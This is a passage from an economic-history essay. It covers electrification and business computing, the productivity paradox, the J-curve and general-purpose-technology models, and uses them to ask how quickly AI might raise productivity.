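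His method cannot rule out that a mill electrified just as it was improving for some other reason, such as a new manager. But he checked some of the supposed benefits of electricity directly and found that the mills did not move to better products or start running night shifts. They did use more capital and energy, though this accounts for relatively little of the rise in output per worker. Average wages also rose, and the best-paid workers gained most.

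Both studies find faster gains than David's account implies, at least for factories that had electricity. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring from different starting points. David counted about forty years from the first central power stations in 1881 to the national surge, while the two studies measure what happened after electricity reached a county or a mill. If each factory gained promptly but few had electricity, the national figures would still have stayed flat for a long time.

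The spread of motors can't fully explain why national productivity surged only in the 1920s. Motors' share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, slightly more than in the following decade. If every new motor had promptly raised productivity, some of the gain should have appeared in the 1910s.

The studies may disagree because they measure different things. Fiszbein and colleagues looked at output per worker, which, unlike David's total factor productivity, can rise because a firm buys more equipment. Output per worker in a county could therefore have risen immediately, before total factor productivity did. But Damron found that extra capital explained little of the gain in North Carolina, which counts against this explanation. The mills he studied may have been unusual, since their industry was growing fast and had rivers to supply cheap power. David's account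 seems right about the 1910s, when many manufacturers had motors but had not yet rebuilt their factories around them. It probably understates how much an existing factory could gain without a new building.

### What engineers had to work out and what had to be built

Immature technology explains much of the delay up to about 1909. Before 1885 most motors produced less than one horsepower. Utilities could not send direct current far at a reasonable cost. Alternating current could be sent farther, but it needed a different motor. Nikola Tesla invented one in 1888 and Westinghouse began selling it in 1892, but operators could not vary its speed without spoiling its performance. Large factories also had to wait until buying electricity was cheaper than running their own steam engines. Faster research might have produced the turbine and the motor some years earlier, as it might have the high-pressure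 steam engine.

Once electricity was cheap, durable equipment became the bigger obstacle. Damron found that mills using water power were less likely to electrify than those using steam, and attributes this to the money they had already sunk in water power. In an extreme case, a shoe factory in Maine was still running its machines from electrically driven line shafts in 1962.

The missing complements included both ideas and physical things, but the basic ideas came early. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding urged manufacturers to adopt group drive, and by 1895 some engineers already held "the extreme view" that every tool should have its own motor (unit drive). By 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to use unit drive eventually, so a highly intelligent machine that proposed it then would not have given engineers a new idea. Unit drive came into general use at least fifteen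 years later.

Manufacturers lacked detailed designs for using electric motors. Machine tools had drive shafts and pulleys made for belts, and in 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a complete redesign of the tools around the motor. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a "trend". Each factory also needed its own layout, and few owners knew how to draw one up. The Detroit Edison Company saw this as an obstacle to sales, and in 1905 it began lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering and installation for free. A capable general problem-solver could have done this design work for many factories at once, but it fell to a small group of specialists who learned it site by site.

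Factories also needed a power supply, which better designs would not have provided. Damron found that being near a hydroelectric plant made a factory more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres. Manufacturers farther away needed someone to build a grid. Suppliers also had to make enough motors for manufacturers across the country to raise their motor capacity about seventyfold between 1899 and 1929. Corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or sole owners. Damron takes this as a sign that many smaller businesses could not raise the capital, though corporations may have differed in other ways too.

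Institutions played a smaller part, mostly in the supply of electricity. David and Wright note that utilities could build large regional networks partly because political changes moved their regulation from individual towns to the states. This shift also helped them attract investors. An engineer could have shown that one large network would be cheaper than dozens of small ones, but legislators still had to change the rules.

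Faster design work would probably have helped most in the 1910s. By then electricity was getting cheaper and manufacturers were installing many motors, often with old shafts and tools made for belts. With good layouts and suitable machine tools, they might have achieved some of the gains of the 1920s several years sooner. They could not have done so in the 1890s, when a large factory without a river nearby still had good reason to prefer steam.

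## Computers in business, 1970s to 2000s

American firms bought computers in large numbers during the 1970s and 1980s, yet output per hour of work grew much more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox, or the productivity paradox. It led Paul David to study the history of the dynamo.

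Old equipment slowed the spread of computers much less than it had slowed the spread of electricity, because firms replaced their computers every few years. By the late 1980s many firms had capable computers but lacked software that suited their business and ways of working that took advantage of it.

### Slow growth in offices full of computers

US labour productivity, or output per hour, grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1% a year after that, according to Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, gives labour productivity growth of 3.4% for 1948–73 and 1.2% for 1979–97. The size of the drop varies with the data and years used, but it is large in both sources. Later revisions of the official data raised the estimate of labour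 productivity growth for 1973–95 to about 1.5% a year. Growth then rose to about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004.

Computers probably did not start the productivity slowdown. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the computer era from 1971, when Intel released its first microprocessor, and note that productivity growth had begun to decline more than a decade earlier. But computers did little to reverse the decline for over twenty years, which is puzzling because firms were spending so much on them. Triplett reports that computers, communications gear and similar devices rose from 22% of business equipment investment in 1977 to 34% in 1997.

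The Census Bureau has good figures on computer use. In October 1984 it added questions on the subject to its monthly survey of about 50,000 households, and it repeated them every few years. Kominski and Newburger (1999), in *Access Denied*, found that about a quarter of workers used a computer in their job in 1984 and about half did in 1997. *Access and Use Issues* quotes the bureau's figure for 1989, and the National Center for Education Statistics' *Percent of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* gives exact figures for 1993 and 1997. The last two figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002) and *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005).

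| Year | Share of US workers using a computer at work |
|---|---|
| 1984 | about 25% |
| 1989 | 36.8% |
| 1993 | 45.8% |
| 1997 | 49.8% |
| 2001 | 53.5% |
| 2003 | 55.5% |

Most of the increase in computer use at work came before 1995, while productivity growth was still poor. Economists now compare the spread of language models with these figures, but the survey counted anyone who used a computer at work, whether for an hour a week or all day, so it measures initial adoption much better than extensive use in production. Use also varied greatly by occupation. Kominski and Newburger found that managers, professionals, technicians and administrative staff accounted for most of it, while service workers, craft workers and labourers had little need for computers.

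### What firms had to build around the computer

Timothy Bresnahan, who co-wrote the standard definition of a general-purpose technology, thinks "the information age" is a poor name for the period because it describes what the computer industry supplied rather than what its customers wanted. Bresnahan and Yin (2010), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, suggest "white-collar automation" instead. Much of modern employment is office work in large organisations that "buy, sell, or decide", and firms bought computers to do this work with less labour.

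A computer could store and sort records, but before a firm could use it for billing or stock control, someone had to write the software and either fit it to the firm's procedures or change the procedures to fit the software. Large firms set up their own computer departments to do this, and later they could also buy programs from specialists such as SAP. Every firm that worked out a new use made computers more valuable, which gave their makers a reason to improve them.

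Bresnahan and Yin also argue that this process could stall. In large organisations it centred on IBM's mainframes. Customers, programmers and IBM all invested in the same design, which worked very well at first but later made it hard to sell these customers a different one. Makers of minicomputers and workstations sold to people the mainframe served badly. Their machines improved until they could compete for IBM's customers too, and Bresnahan and Yin say growth then picked up. They saw the same pattern with Microsoft and the personal computer, and expected the challenge to come from products designed for consumers. Their history is plausible, but it does not measure how much the dominance of IBM or Microsoft slowed growth.

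The best measurements come from individual firms. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared growth in computers with growth in output at 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994, allowing for changes in labour and other equipment. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as their cost would suggest, but over five to seven years they added up to five times as much.

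Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that firms had spent the intervening years investing in other things to go with the computers, such as new procedures and training, which do not appear in the usual data. This is probably right, though some of the difference between the one-year and seven-year estimates could come from errors in firms' records of their computers. These errors obscure small changes over one year more than large changes over seven, so the one-year estimate may be too low.

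*Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), by Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, examined the other investments that firms made alongside computers. It combined data on computers at several hundred large firms with a survey of how the firms organised work. Firms with more computers tended to give ordinary employees more say over their work, rely more on teams and employ more educated people. Computers were also associated with higher productivity in firms that had made these changes.

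An insurance company illustrates why the changes might go together. If every employee can see a customer's full record on a screen, one person can settle a claim that several clerks used to handle. But that person has to know more than any of the clerks did, and managers have to trust them with the decision. The survey recorded each firm's practices only once, in the mid-1990s, so its data cannot be used to determine whether computers made reorganisation worthwhile or whether well-managed firms simply adopted computers and reorganised.

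A new firm can avoid reorganising by designing its work around computers from the start. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) used Census records to show that firms that first hired employees in 1978 or later had 42% of American payroll jobs by 1998, while older firms as a group had shrunk. But new firms usually create a large share of new jobs, so computing may not be the reason.

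Esposito and Zhang, who work for the AI company micro1, also compared industries by their exposure to automation patents. For each additional standard deviation of exposure, employment in 1982 at firms founded before 1977 was lower by about 5% of the industry's 1978 workforce. Newer firms seem to have offset some of this shortfall by 1998, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

### The productivity J-curve

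Reorganising takes time and can distort productivity statistics in the meantime. Staff who redesign a firm's work produce something valuable, but national accounts mostly count what the firm sells. The result is a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips or stalls during the reorganisation and then rises.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year, and ignore its other costs. For two years, the firm takes ten of them off their usual work to redesign its procedures around a new computer system. In the third year, the ten return to their usual work, and the new procedures raise the firm's output to $11 million.

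| Year | Employees on the redesign | Output counted | Measured productivity | Productivity with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10 million | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | $9 million | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | $9 million | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | $11 million | 110 | 105 |

In years 1 and 2 the firm produces $9 million of goods and $1 million of redesign, so its actual productivity has not changed. The statistics leave out the redesign and show a 10% fall.

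In year 3 the statistics overstate productivity instead. The firm is now using its new procedures, a $2 million asset, in production. If the asset has to earn $500,000 a year to be worth its cost, the firm's inputs that year are $10.5 million rather than $10 million. Its output is $11 million, so its true productivity is 11 divided by 10.5, or about 1.05. Because the statistics omit the asset, the whole increase in output appears as a productivity gain. Measured productivity rises 22% between years 2 and 3, when the true improvement is about 5%.

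Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) applied this reasoning to the US economy in *The Productivity J-Curve*. They estimated that counting the intangible investments that accompanied computer hardware and software would make total factor productivity at the end of 2017 15.9% higher than the official measure. The corrected figure is higher, so the economy as a whole was still in a position like years 1 and 2, with more uncounted investment than uncounted return.

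Economists estimated how much firms had invested in their procedures by comparing the stock market value of firms that owned computers with what the computers had cost. It is hard to see how else to value a firm's procedures, but share prices also reflect monopoly profits and investors' moods.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, the J-curve explains only part of the slowdown. If the gap had built up evenly from 1971, it would have amounted to about 0.3 percentage points a year, while total factor productivity growth fell by 1.7 points after 1973.

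### Rival explanations

Another explanation is that computers were too small a part of the economy to make much difference. Businesses spent a lot on them but threw them away so quickly that the stock stayed small. Triplett puts computers at around 2% or less of the nation's capital stock. Under growth accounting, if computers made up 1% of costs and firms increased their stock by 20% a year, computers would contribute only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

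The studies that Triplett reviews found a similar contribution for the 1980s. When one study assumed that computers earned much higher returns than other equipment, the contribution rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

I think this is the best answer to Solow for the 1980s, since no plausible return on so small a stock could have made up for a slowdown of nearly two percentage points. It also fits the later revival, because Jovanovic and Rousseau show that the share of computers and software in the capital stock was still rising quickly around 2000. But it does not rule out reorganisation as part of the explanation, since firms may have bought so few computers partly because they had not yet worked out what to do with more.

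Some economists blamed the statistics more generally. Banks and insurers were among the heaviest users of computers, and their output is hard to measure. A cash machine lets customers withdraw money at midnight, but that improvement may add nothing to a bank's recorded output. Poor measurement can explain a slowdown, however, only if it got worse or if the badly measured industries grew. Services did grow, but Triplett notes that more than half of American workers were already outside farming, mining, construction and manufacturing in 1940. Measurement error probably hid some of the benefits of computers, but it does not easily explain why growth fell after 1973 or why it recovered after 1995.

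In 2000 the economist Robert Gordon argued that the recovery in productivity growth came largely from the manufacture of computers and other durable goods, and that the firms using computers had gained little. Later data showed large gains among users in retail, wholesale and finance. But when Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues (2014) studied manufacturing outside the computer industry, they found little sign that heavy users of information technology had faster productivity growth after the late 1990s. Where output per worker did grow faster, output was falling and employment was falling even more quickly. Computers did bring productivity gains, but some industries waited much longer for them than others, and some may never have received them.

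### Know-how and equipment

Immature technology explains much of the delay before the mid-1980s. Early computers were expensive and could do little for most office workers. They were also improving so fast that a firm could get a much better one for its money by waiting two years. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had, and suggest this as one reason information technology spread more slowly.

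Networks arrived later still. In 1997 only 17% of people who used a computer at work also used the internet there, or roughly one in twelve of all workers. By 2001 about two in five workers went online or used e-mail at work. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but the increase is too large to be explained by that difference. Firms could start using the network quickly because the computers were already on people's desks.

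Durable hardware mattered least, but old software was a larger obstacle. A company that had spent twenty years writing programs for an IBM mainframe could not easily move them to another maker's machine, which gave IBM much of its hold over its customers. Rewriting software is an intellectual task, so a capable general problem-solver could have made switching much cheaper.

Few institutions stood in the way. Nobody needed a licence to put a computer on an office desk.

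The remaining explanation is the missing complements, which were mostly know-how: software, procedures, and people who could use both. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's results suggest that a large firm took at least five to seven years to get the full benefit of its computers. The national delay was much longer because firms started at different times and the early machines were not worth reorganising for. More than twenty years passed between the first microprocessor and the revival of productivity growth in 1995.

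A general problem-solver could have written much of the software and proposed better procedures, perhaps saving firms several years in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It would have helped less with the rest of the reorganisation, because managers would still have had to give up some control and employees would still have had to learn new jobs, unless the machine did those jobs too. Triplett makes the related point that a faster computer barely speeds up typing a letter, because the typist is often the bottleneck. A machine that could write the letter itself would have removed that bottleneck, but no computer of the 1990s could reliably write letters.

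## Why the payoff comes late: the economists' model

Firms took years to produce the software and procedures that made computers profitable, even though these were worth a great deal. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg explain how such delays can happen even when everyone acts sensibly. The benefits of a general-purpose technology come from inventions by both its makers and its users, who fund their research separately. Each side's work benefits the other, but neither is paid for all the benefit it creates, so both invest less than would be best for the two together.

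The model can show that innovation will be slower than it could be, but forecasters can't use it to work out whether the payoff will take five years or fifty. It is still useful to them because it includes the conditions that cause the delay, and a general problem-solver might change some of those conditions.

### One maker and many users

In the model, one industry makes the technology and chooses its quality and price. For a microprocessor, quality includes its speed and number of transistors. Many other industries buy the technology and do their own research to apply it. Transistors went first into hearing aids, then radios, then televisions and computers, and engineers had to work out each use separately.

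In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, z is the quality of the general-purpose technology and T is the user's own level of technology. For a company that makes personal computers, T might be the effective speed of the finished machine. The key assumption is that improvements in z and T make each other more valuable. A faster chip makes it more worthwhile to design a better computer, and better computers increase sales of the next chip.

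A user keeps doing research until the next small advance would cost as much as it would earn. If Π is the user's income before research costs, p is the price of the technology and C is the cost of research, the user stops where

∂Π(p, z, T)/∂T = C′(T).

The key assumption makes ∂²Π/∂z∂T positive, so a rise in z raises the left-hand side and the user does more research. The maker responds in the same way to a rise in T. A better or cheaper technology also attracts industries that had no use for it before, and their purchases give the maker another reason to improve it.

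This feedback can keep investment low as well as raise it. An equilibrium is a pair of investment levels that neither side would want to change on its own. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point out that there are typically several equilibria, including at least one with low investment and one with high investment.

### Too little, too late

The model has two externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on someone other than the person who makes the decision.

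The vertical externality is between the maker and each user. No price gives both sides the full return on their work. To pay for its research, the maker has to charge more than it costs to produce one more chip. At that higher price, users buy fewer chips and gain less from their own research. Charging only the cost of production would give users the right incentive but leave the maker no money for research. If the maker could charge every customer the most that customer would pay, it would earn the full value of its improvements, but users would earn nothing from theirs.

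The horizontal externality is between users. An industry that finds a new use for chips buys more of them, which gives the maker a reason to improve them, and every other industry then gets a better chip. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Defense Department wanted components well beyond what manufacturers could make, and took on part of the risk by promising to buy them. Other buyers benefited too. Similarly, each factory that joined a regional electricity network helped make power cheaper for the rest, but its owner had no reason to count that benefit when deciding whether to join.

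These externalities lead to too little innovation. Suppose the maker and the users both start at the levels of research that would be best for everyone together. The maker doesn't receive the gains that go to users, so it can make more profit by spending a little less on research. The technology is then slightly worse, so users cut their research too. The maker's sales fall, which gives it a reason to cut again, and some industries stop using the technology altogether. The cuts end at an equilibrium with less advanced technology on both sides and fewer users.

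This is true even of the best equilibrium. The proof assumes, however, that the maker's share of the gains does not grow as the technology improves. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg consider this more plausible than the alternative but do not prove it.

Innovation also comes too late, because each side has to wait for the other. In a second version of the model, the maker and the users take turns developing their next generation of technology. If users can predict the maker's next few steps, they invest with those steps in mind. Otherwise, they act as though the maker's technology will stay as it is, so every step is smaller and the process stops at a lower level.

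In the early 1990s, computer makers knew that Intel planned to release a chip called the 586 in late 1992, with about 2 million transistors and at least twice the performance of its predecessor. They could do some of the design work in advance, but they needed the actual chip to finish it. Suppose that progress requires six turns, alternating between chip makers and computer makers, and that each turn takes two years of work. If neither side can start until the other has finished, this takes twelve years. If each side can do half its work in advance, it takes six.

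A maker and a user could sign a contract to coordinate their improvements. This would benefit every other user as well, so each user would rather somebody else signed. Such contracts are also hard to enforce. A dominant firm can sometimes coordinate improvements informally, as IBM and AT&T did for many years in computing and telecommunications. Detroit Edison got around the problem another way, by paying for some of its customers' innovation through free engineering for factories.

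Bresnahan and Trajtenberg showed that the delay follows from their model's assumptions. They proposed a statistical test of the model, using research spending and productivity, but did not carry it out. Their paper doesn't show how much of the delay in any real case came from these externalities. The externalities probably contributed very little to the delay for early steam engines, where the main problem was that the engines burned too much coal.

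### An example with two firms

The numbers in this example are invented. A technology maker and a user firm each decide whether to improve, without knowing what the other will do. Improving costs 6. If both improve, each receives 10. If only one improves, it receives 4 and the other receives 2. If neither does, both receive nothing. Their gains after subtracting the cost are as follows, with the maker's first.

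| | User improves | User does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker improves** | 4, 4 | −2, 2 |
| **Maker does not improve** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the maker expects the user to improve, it should improve too, because 4 is more than 2. If it expects the user to do nothing, it should also do nothing, because it would lose 2 by improving alone. The user is in the same position. The game has two equilibria, one in which both improve and a stagnant one in which neither does. Both firms would prefer the first, but neither can reach it alone.

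The stagnant equilibrium depends on the maker's doubt about how the user will respond. If the maker were sure that the user would notice an improvement and follow, it would improve first.

In this example the better equilibrium is also the best possible outcome, so the example is more optimistic than Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. If the cost were 9, the externality would stop both firms from improving. Each would still gain 1 if both improved, but it could gain 2 by leaving the work to the other.

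If the maker's cost is again 6 but the user's cost falls to 3, as it might if the technology could help invent its own applications, the user gains 1 by improving alone and 7 if the maker improves too. The user will therefore improve regardless of what it expects the maker to do. The maker can rely on this, so it improves too. The stagnant equilibrium disappears without a contract or any reduction in the maker's cost.

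This works only if the existing version of the technology can already cut the user's cost. If the improved version were needed for that, the maker would still lose 2 by improving alone, and both firms could remain stuck.

Suppose instead that the user already has a good design but lacks a building or a permit, which still costs 6. The gains are the same as in the table, so stagnation is possible again. If the user needs both a design and a building, cheaper design helps only if it brings the total cost below 4, the user's gain from improving alone. If the building costs 5, even a free design would not be enough.

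Economists call a tool that makes research more productive, such as the microscope, an invention in the method of inventing. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mention in a footnote that a better technology might lower its users' cost of inventing, but they leave this out because it would not alter their analysis. That was reasonable, since they wanted to show that innovation falls short of the ideal, which would be true either way. The omission matters much more for forecasting how long the payoff will take.

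### A time to sow and a time to reap

Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, growth comes in cycles, each beginning with a new general-purpose technology. In the first phase, firms keep producing goods with the old technology while inventors develop components for the new one. Growth picks up only in the second phase, which begins once there are enough components to make switching worthwhile.

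Output may fall during the first phase. Petsas (2009), in *General Purpose Technologies and their Implications for International Trade*, explains that the people who develop the components would otherwise have been producing goods. The economy loses their output immediately and gets nothing back until the new technology is ready to use. This is much like the productivity J-curve, but across the whole economy.

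To see how long the slump might last, suppose that a given workforce can make 100 units of goods with the old technology, or 25 units for each available component with the new one. Firms have no reason to switch until there are five components. If inventors complete one every three years, firms won't use the new technology for fifteen years, and output will stay below its old level throughout.

Petsas's earlier paper, *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, notes the further assumption that components developed for an old technology do not suit a new one. That assumption is too strict for electricity, since the first electric factories benefited somewhat from motors while keeping their old shafts and belts.

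Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, later allowed for differences between industries. In their model, each industry that adopts the technology sets off another cycle of slump and growth, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the series. They applied the model to the transistor, which makers of hearing aids and computers adopted early and the telephone and car industries adopted late.

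The initial slump is the weakest part of this theory. Bekar and colleagues found that the slump is inevitable only in the early models and depends on unrealistic assumptions. One is that the economy uses a single general-purpose technology at a time. Another is that everyone recognises the technology as soon as it arrives and can predict its value over its whole life, which nobody could have done for the steam engine in 1712.

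Bekar and colleagues prefer a later model, which two of them developed, in which several technologies overlap and nobody can see far ahead. Across many runs, a new technology's arrival had no consistent effect on growth, because one technology's slump often coincided with another's boom. A slump could still occur if several technologies arrived together or one was unusually powerful.

The historical record is also mixed. Jovanovic and Rousseau found a slump and recovery for electricity and information technology, but Bekar and colleagues see no clear sign of one for railways, iron steamships, lasers or biotechnology. So if no slump follows the arrival of AI, that would be poor evidence that AI isn't a general-purpose technology, or that its complements are already in place.

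### What a general problem-solver would change

In these models, the delay depends partly on how much work people must do to invent complements. A general problem-solver would change this condition more than any other. If it halved the time needed to invent each component in the illustration above, firms could switch after seven and a half years instead of fifteen. The slump might also be shallower, because people could keep producing goods while machines did the inventing, although the machines would need chips and electricity that have other uses. These gains would not apply to components that take three years because somebody has to build or test them.

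The delay also depends on how well each side can forecast what the other will do. A general problem-solver could help by studying a supplier's plans and preparing designs for several possible versions of the next product, so that less work remained when the product arrived. But it could not easily discover what the supplier was keeping secret or had not yet decided. A problem-solver that improved quickly and unpredictably would also make forecasting harder for its users. A firm might put off a two-year software project because the next version of the problem-solver might make the software unnecessary, much as firms in the 1970s had good reason to wait for better computers.

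A general problem-solver would help least with the problem that makers and users decide separately. The maker would still have to charge more than its costs of production, and each user would still ignore the benefits of its own research to other users. Cheaper invention can make these externalities less harmful, as it did in the two-firm example, but it doesn't remove them. The maker could avoid some of them by doing its customers' innovation itself. Detroit Edison needed engineers to visit one factory at a time, whereas the maker of a general problem-solver could use the same system to design applications for many industries at once. The maker would still need access to each customer's records and premises, and the customer might not want to depend so heavily on one supplier.

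Regulators and legislators also make their own decisions, and they do not share in the profits. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggest that institutions change much more slowly than leading technologies, so an economy can "get stuck" with institutions that suited the previous technology. They offer this as a hypothesis for historians to test. If it is right, faster invention would mean that institutions cause a larger share of the remaining delay.

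A technology that can be used almost anywhere needs more complements, because different kinds of user need different ones. A good layout for an electric textile mill, for example, was little help to a shoe manufacturer. Bekar and colleagues add that general-purpose technologies typically require changes in political and social structures as well as in industry. More users bring more money for improving the technology, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note that the loss from poor coordination also rises with the number and range of industries involved.

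A general problem-solver could move between industries without anyone rebuilding it, which would remove some of the engineering that each new use of the transistor required. But a hospital and a bank using the same system would still have different records, staff and legal duties. The hospital would need rules about who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, and those rules would not help the bank decide who is responsible for a bad loan.

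## Whether these histories make a base rate

The economists' model explains why the payoff may come late, but not how late. Hanson bases his estimate of "decades" on the histories of steam, electricity and computers. Other economists have measured the spread of many technologies at once. Their best-known figure, an average of 45 years, measures how long technologies took to arrive in a country. It doesn't directly support Hanson's estimate, because a technology can arrive long before it raises productivity.

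### Forty-five years from invention to arrival

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that the average adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, was 45 years.

Comin and Hobijn inferred the date of first use from the shape of later growth. The working version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), in which the average is 47 years, explains the method. For each country they had a yearly measure of use, such as the tonnage of its steamships or the number of its cars. They treated a technology as a stream of improved versions. A country that has only a few versions gains a lot from one more, while a country that has many gains little, so use grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Leaving out their adjustments for national income, the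 equation is

log of use in year t = a + bt + c ln(t − T),

where T is the year of adoption. Subtracting the year of invention from T gives the lag. The last term grows by about c/(t − T) a year, which is c/5 five years after adoption and c/50 fifty years after. If growth is still slowing sharply in one country but has settled into a steady trend in another, the first country must have started later. The amount each country uses goes into a, so it does not affect the estimated date. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data and assumed that they were the same everywhere.

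They dated the invention of steam and motor ships to an American patent of 1788, and estimated that the United States adopted the technology in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The method often fails. Of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, they kept estimates for only 836. Most of the other estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

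The average is a poor guide to any single technology because the standard deviation is 39 years. Differences between technologies explain about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

An adoption lag also doesn't show when productivity will rise. Comin and Hobijn date electricity from 1882, when the first commercial power station opened in New York. Americans were using it from the start, but productivity in their factories did not surge until 37 years later. Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average is only coincidentally close to the forty years or so that Paul David counted for electricity. He measured the wait for a productivity gain in one rich country, while they measured the wait for first use across rich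 and poor countries.

### Newer technologies arrive sooner

Comin and Hobijn also found that the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption was 4.3 years shorter, on average, for a technology invented ten years later. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work for the World Intellectual Property Organization to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and renewable energy. The average lag in their study is 41 years, but it is 14 years for personal computers and 6 for the internet.

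Extending the trend to AI gives an impossible, negative lag. Personal computers date from 1973 in these data. If lags shrink by 4.3 years a decade, a technology invented in 2022 would have a lag 21 years shorter than theirs, or minus seven years. Comin and Hobijn say that the trend cannot go on forever. Fink and colleagues instead fitted a percentage decline, which never reaches zero. Extended to 2022, their equation gives a lag of about eight years, or about a year and a half if fitted only to technologies invented after 1990.

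The data also make the trend towards faster adoption look stronger than it is. Comin and Hobijn's series end in 2003, twenty years after the date they give for the internet's invention, so their average leaves out any country that would take longer than that to adopt it. The kind of technology matters too. Fink and colleagues put the lag for solar power at 56 years, longer than the 49 they give for electricity, although the solar cell came 72 years later. Their only technologies from after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, and for these they counted everyone within reach of a signal, including people who didn't use it. Software that runs on phones and computers people already own might spread just as fast, but that would be because the equipment is already in place rather than because the software was invented recently.

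### Arrival and depth of use

A technology can arrive in a country early and still see little use there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) measures arrival and use separately. A late arrival shifts a country's adoption curve sideways, and light use shifts it down. Over two centuries, poor countries closed much of the gap in arrival times but fell further behind in how much they used each technology once they had it.

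Fink and colleagues found that developing countries use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies, on average, and cars 24% as intensively. Before 1990, newer inventions tended to have wider gaps. Mobile networks reversed this pattern. Developing countries scored 135% for 4G, but that figure measures signal coverage, which is weak evidence of deep use.

Forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve to the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that this shape no longer fits once the measure includes how much each adopter uses the technology. The number of users can therefore level off while existing users are still making more use of it, as happened when factory owners who already had motors rebuilt their factories around the motors.

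### Electricity and computers compared

Most of the technologies in these data sets, such as MRI scanners, are much narrower than steam or electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the spread of electricity and information technology in the United States. They started the electricity era in 1894, when electricity reached 1% of horsepower in the median industry, and the information technology era in 1971, when information technology reached 1% of the median industry's capital stock.

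Electrification levelled off around 1929, after 35 years. Information technology was still spreading when Jovanovic and Rousseau published in 2005, 34 years after its starting date. Electricity's spread stopped accelerating after about 11 years, and information technology's after about 26. Electricity also reached all manufacturing industries at about the same time. By 1975, computers and software made up over 5% of the capital stock in the leading industries, but some others made little use of them until after 1985.

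Information technology spread more slowly than electricity even though its price fell far faster, so a steep fall in price does not guarantee quick adoption. Part of the difference may arise because adoption was measured differently, as electricity's share of horsepower but computers' share of all capital.

In both eras, productivity growth was lower than in the decades just before, and the slowdown was worse for information technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that the two eras were instances of the same process. If so, growth should pick up after the slowdown, as it had with electricity, and they expected the first half of the 21st century to outperform the 1950s and 1960s. The economist Diego Comin writes in an essay on AI that the American revival of the mid-1990s lasted a decade, so it was nearly over when Jovanovic and Rousseau published. Their forecast runs to 2050 and could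 still come true, but it shows that one precedent is weak evidence of how long a boom will last.

### Is there a class to take a rate from?

Some economic historians doubt that general-purpose technologies form a useful category. Alexander Field questioned it in *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* Bekar and colleagues, who defend the category, quote his 2011 objection that the cotton gin had one purpose but arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen is general-purpose and contributes little. Field also doubted that the histories of steam, electricity and information technology were similar enough to support general conclusions.

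Bekar and colleagues answer the first objection with a stricter definition. One of its six criteria is that the technology has no close substitutes. Electricity meets this criterion because nothing can replace it in a computer, while a felt-tipped pen fails because a pencil can do most of what it does. They answer Field's other doubt by pointing out that economists also group very different firms together as monopolies, because the grouping is useful in their theories.

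This is a reasonable defence of using the category in growth models, but it does not help forecast dates. None of the six criteria concerns speed, and Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave effects on national productivity out of their definition. They count lasers, which shops, hospitals and observatories all use, as a general-purpose technology. Yet lasers fitted into the existing economy and caused no disruption visible in national statistics. The class also includes the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. Showing that AI belongs to a class this varied would not show that its benefits will take decades to arrive.

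In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents to test whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. They reasoned that if a technology makes invention easier in many fields, later patents from many fields should cite its patents. Electricity patents received fewer citations than other patents, and from a narrower range of fields. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

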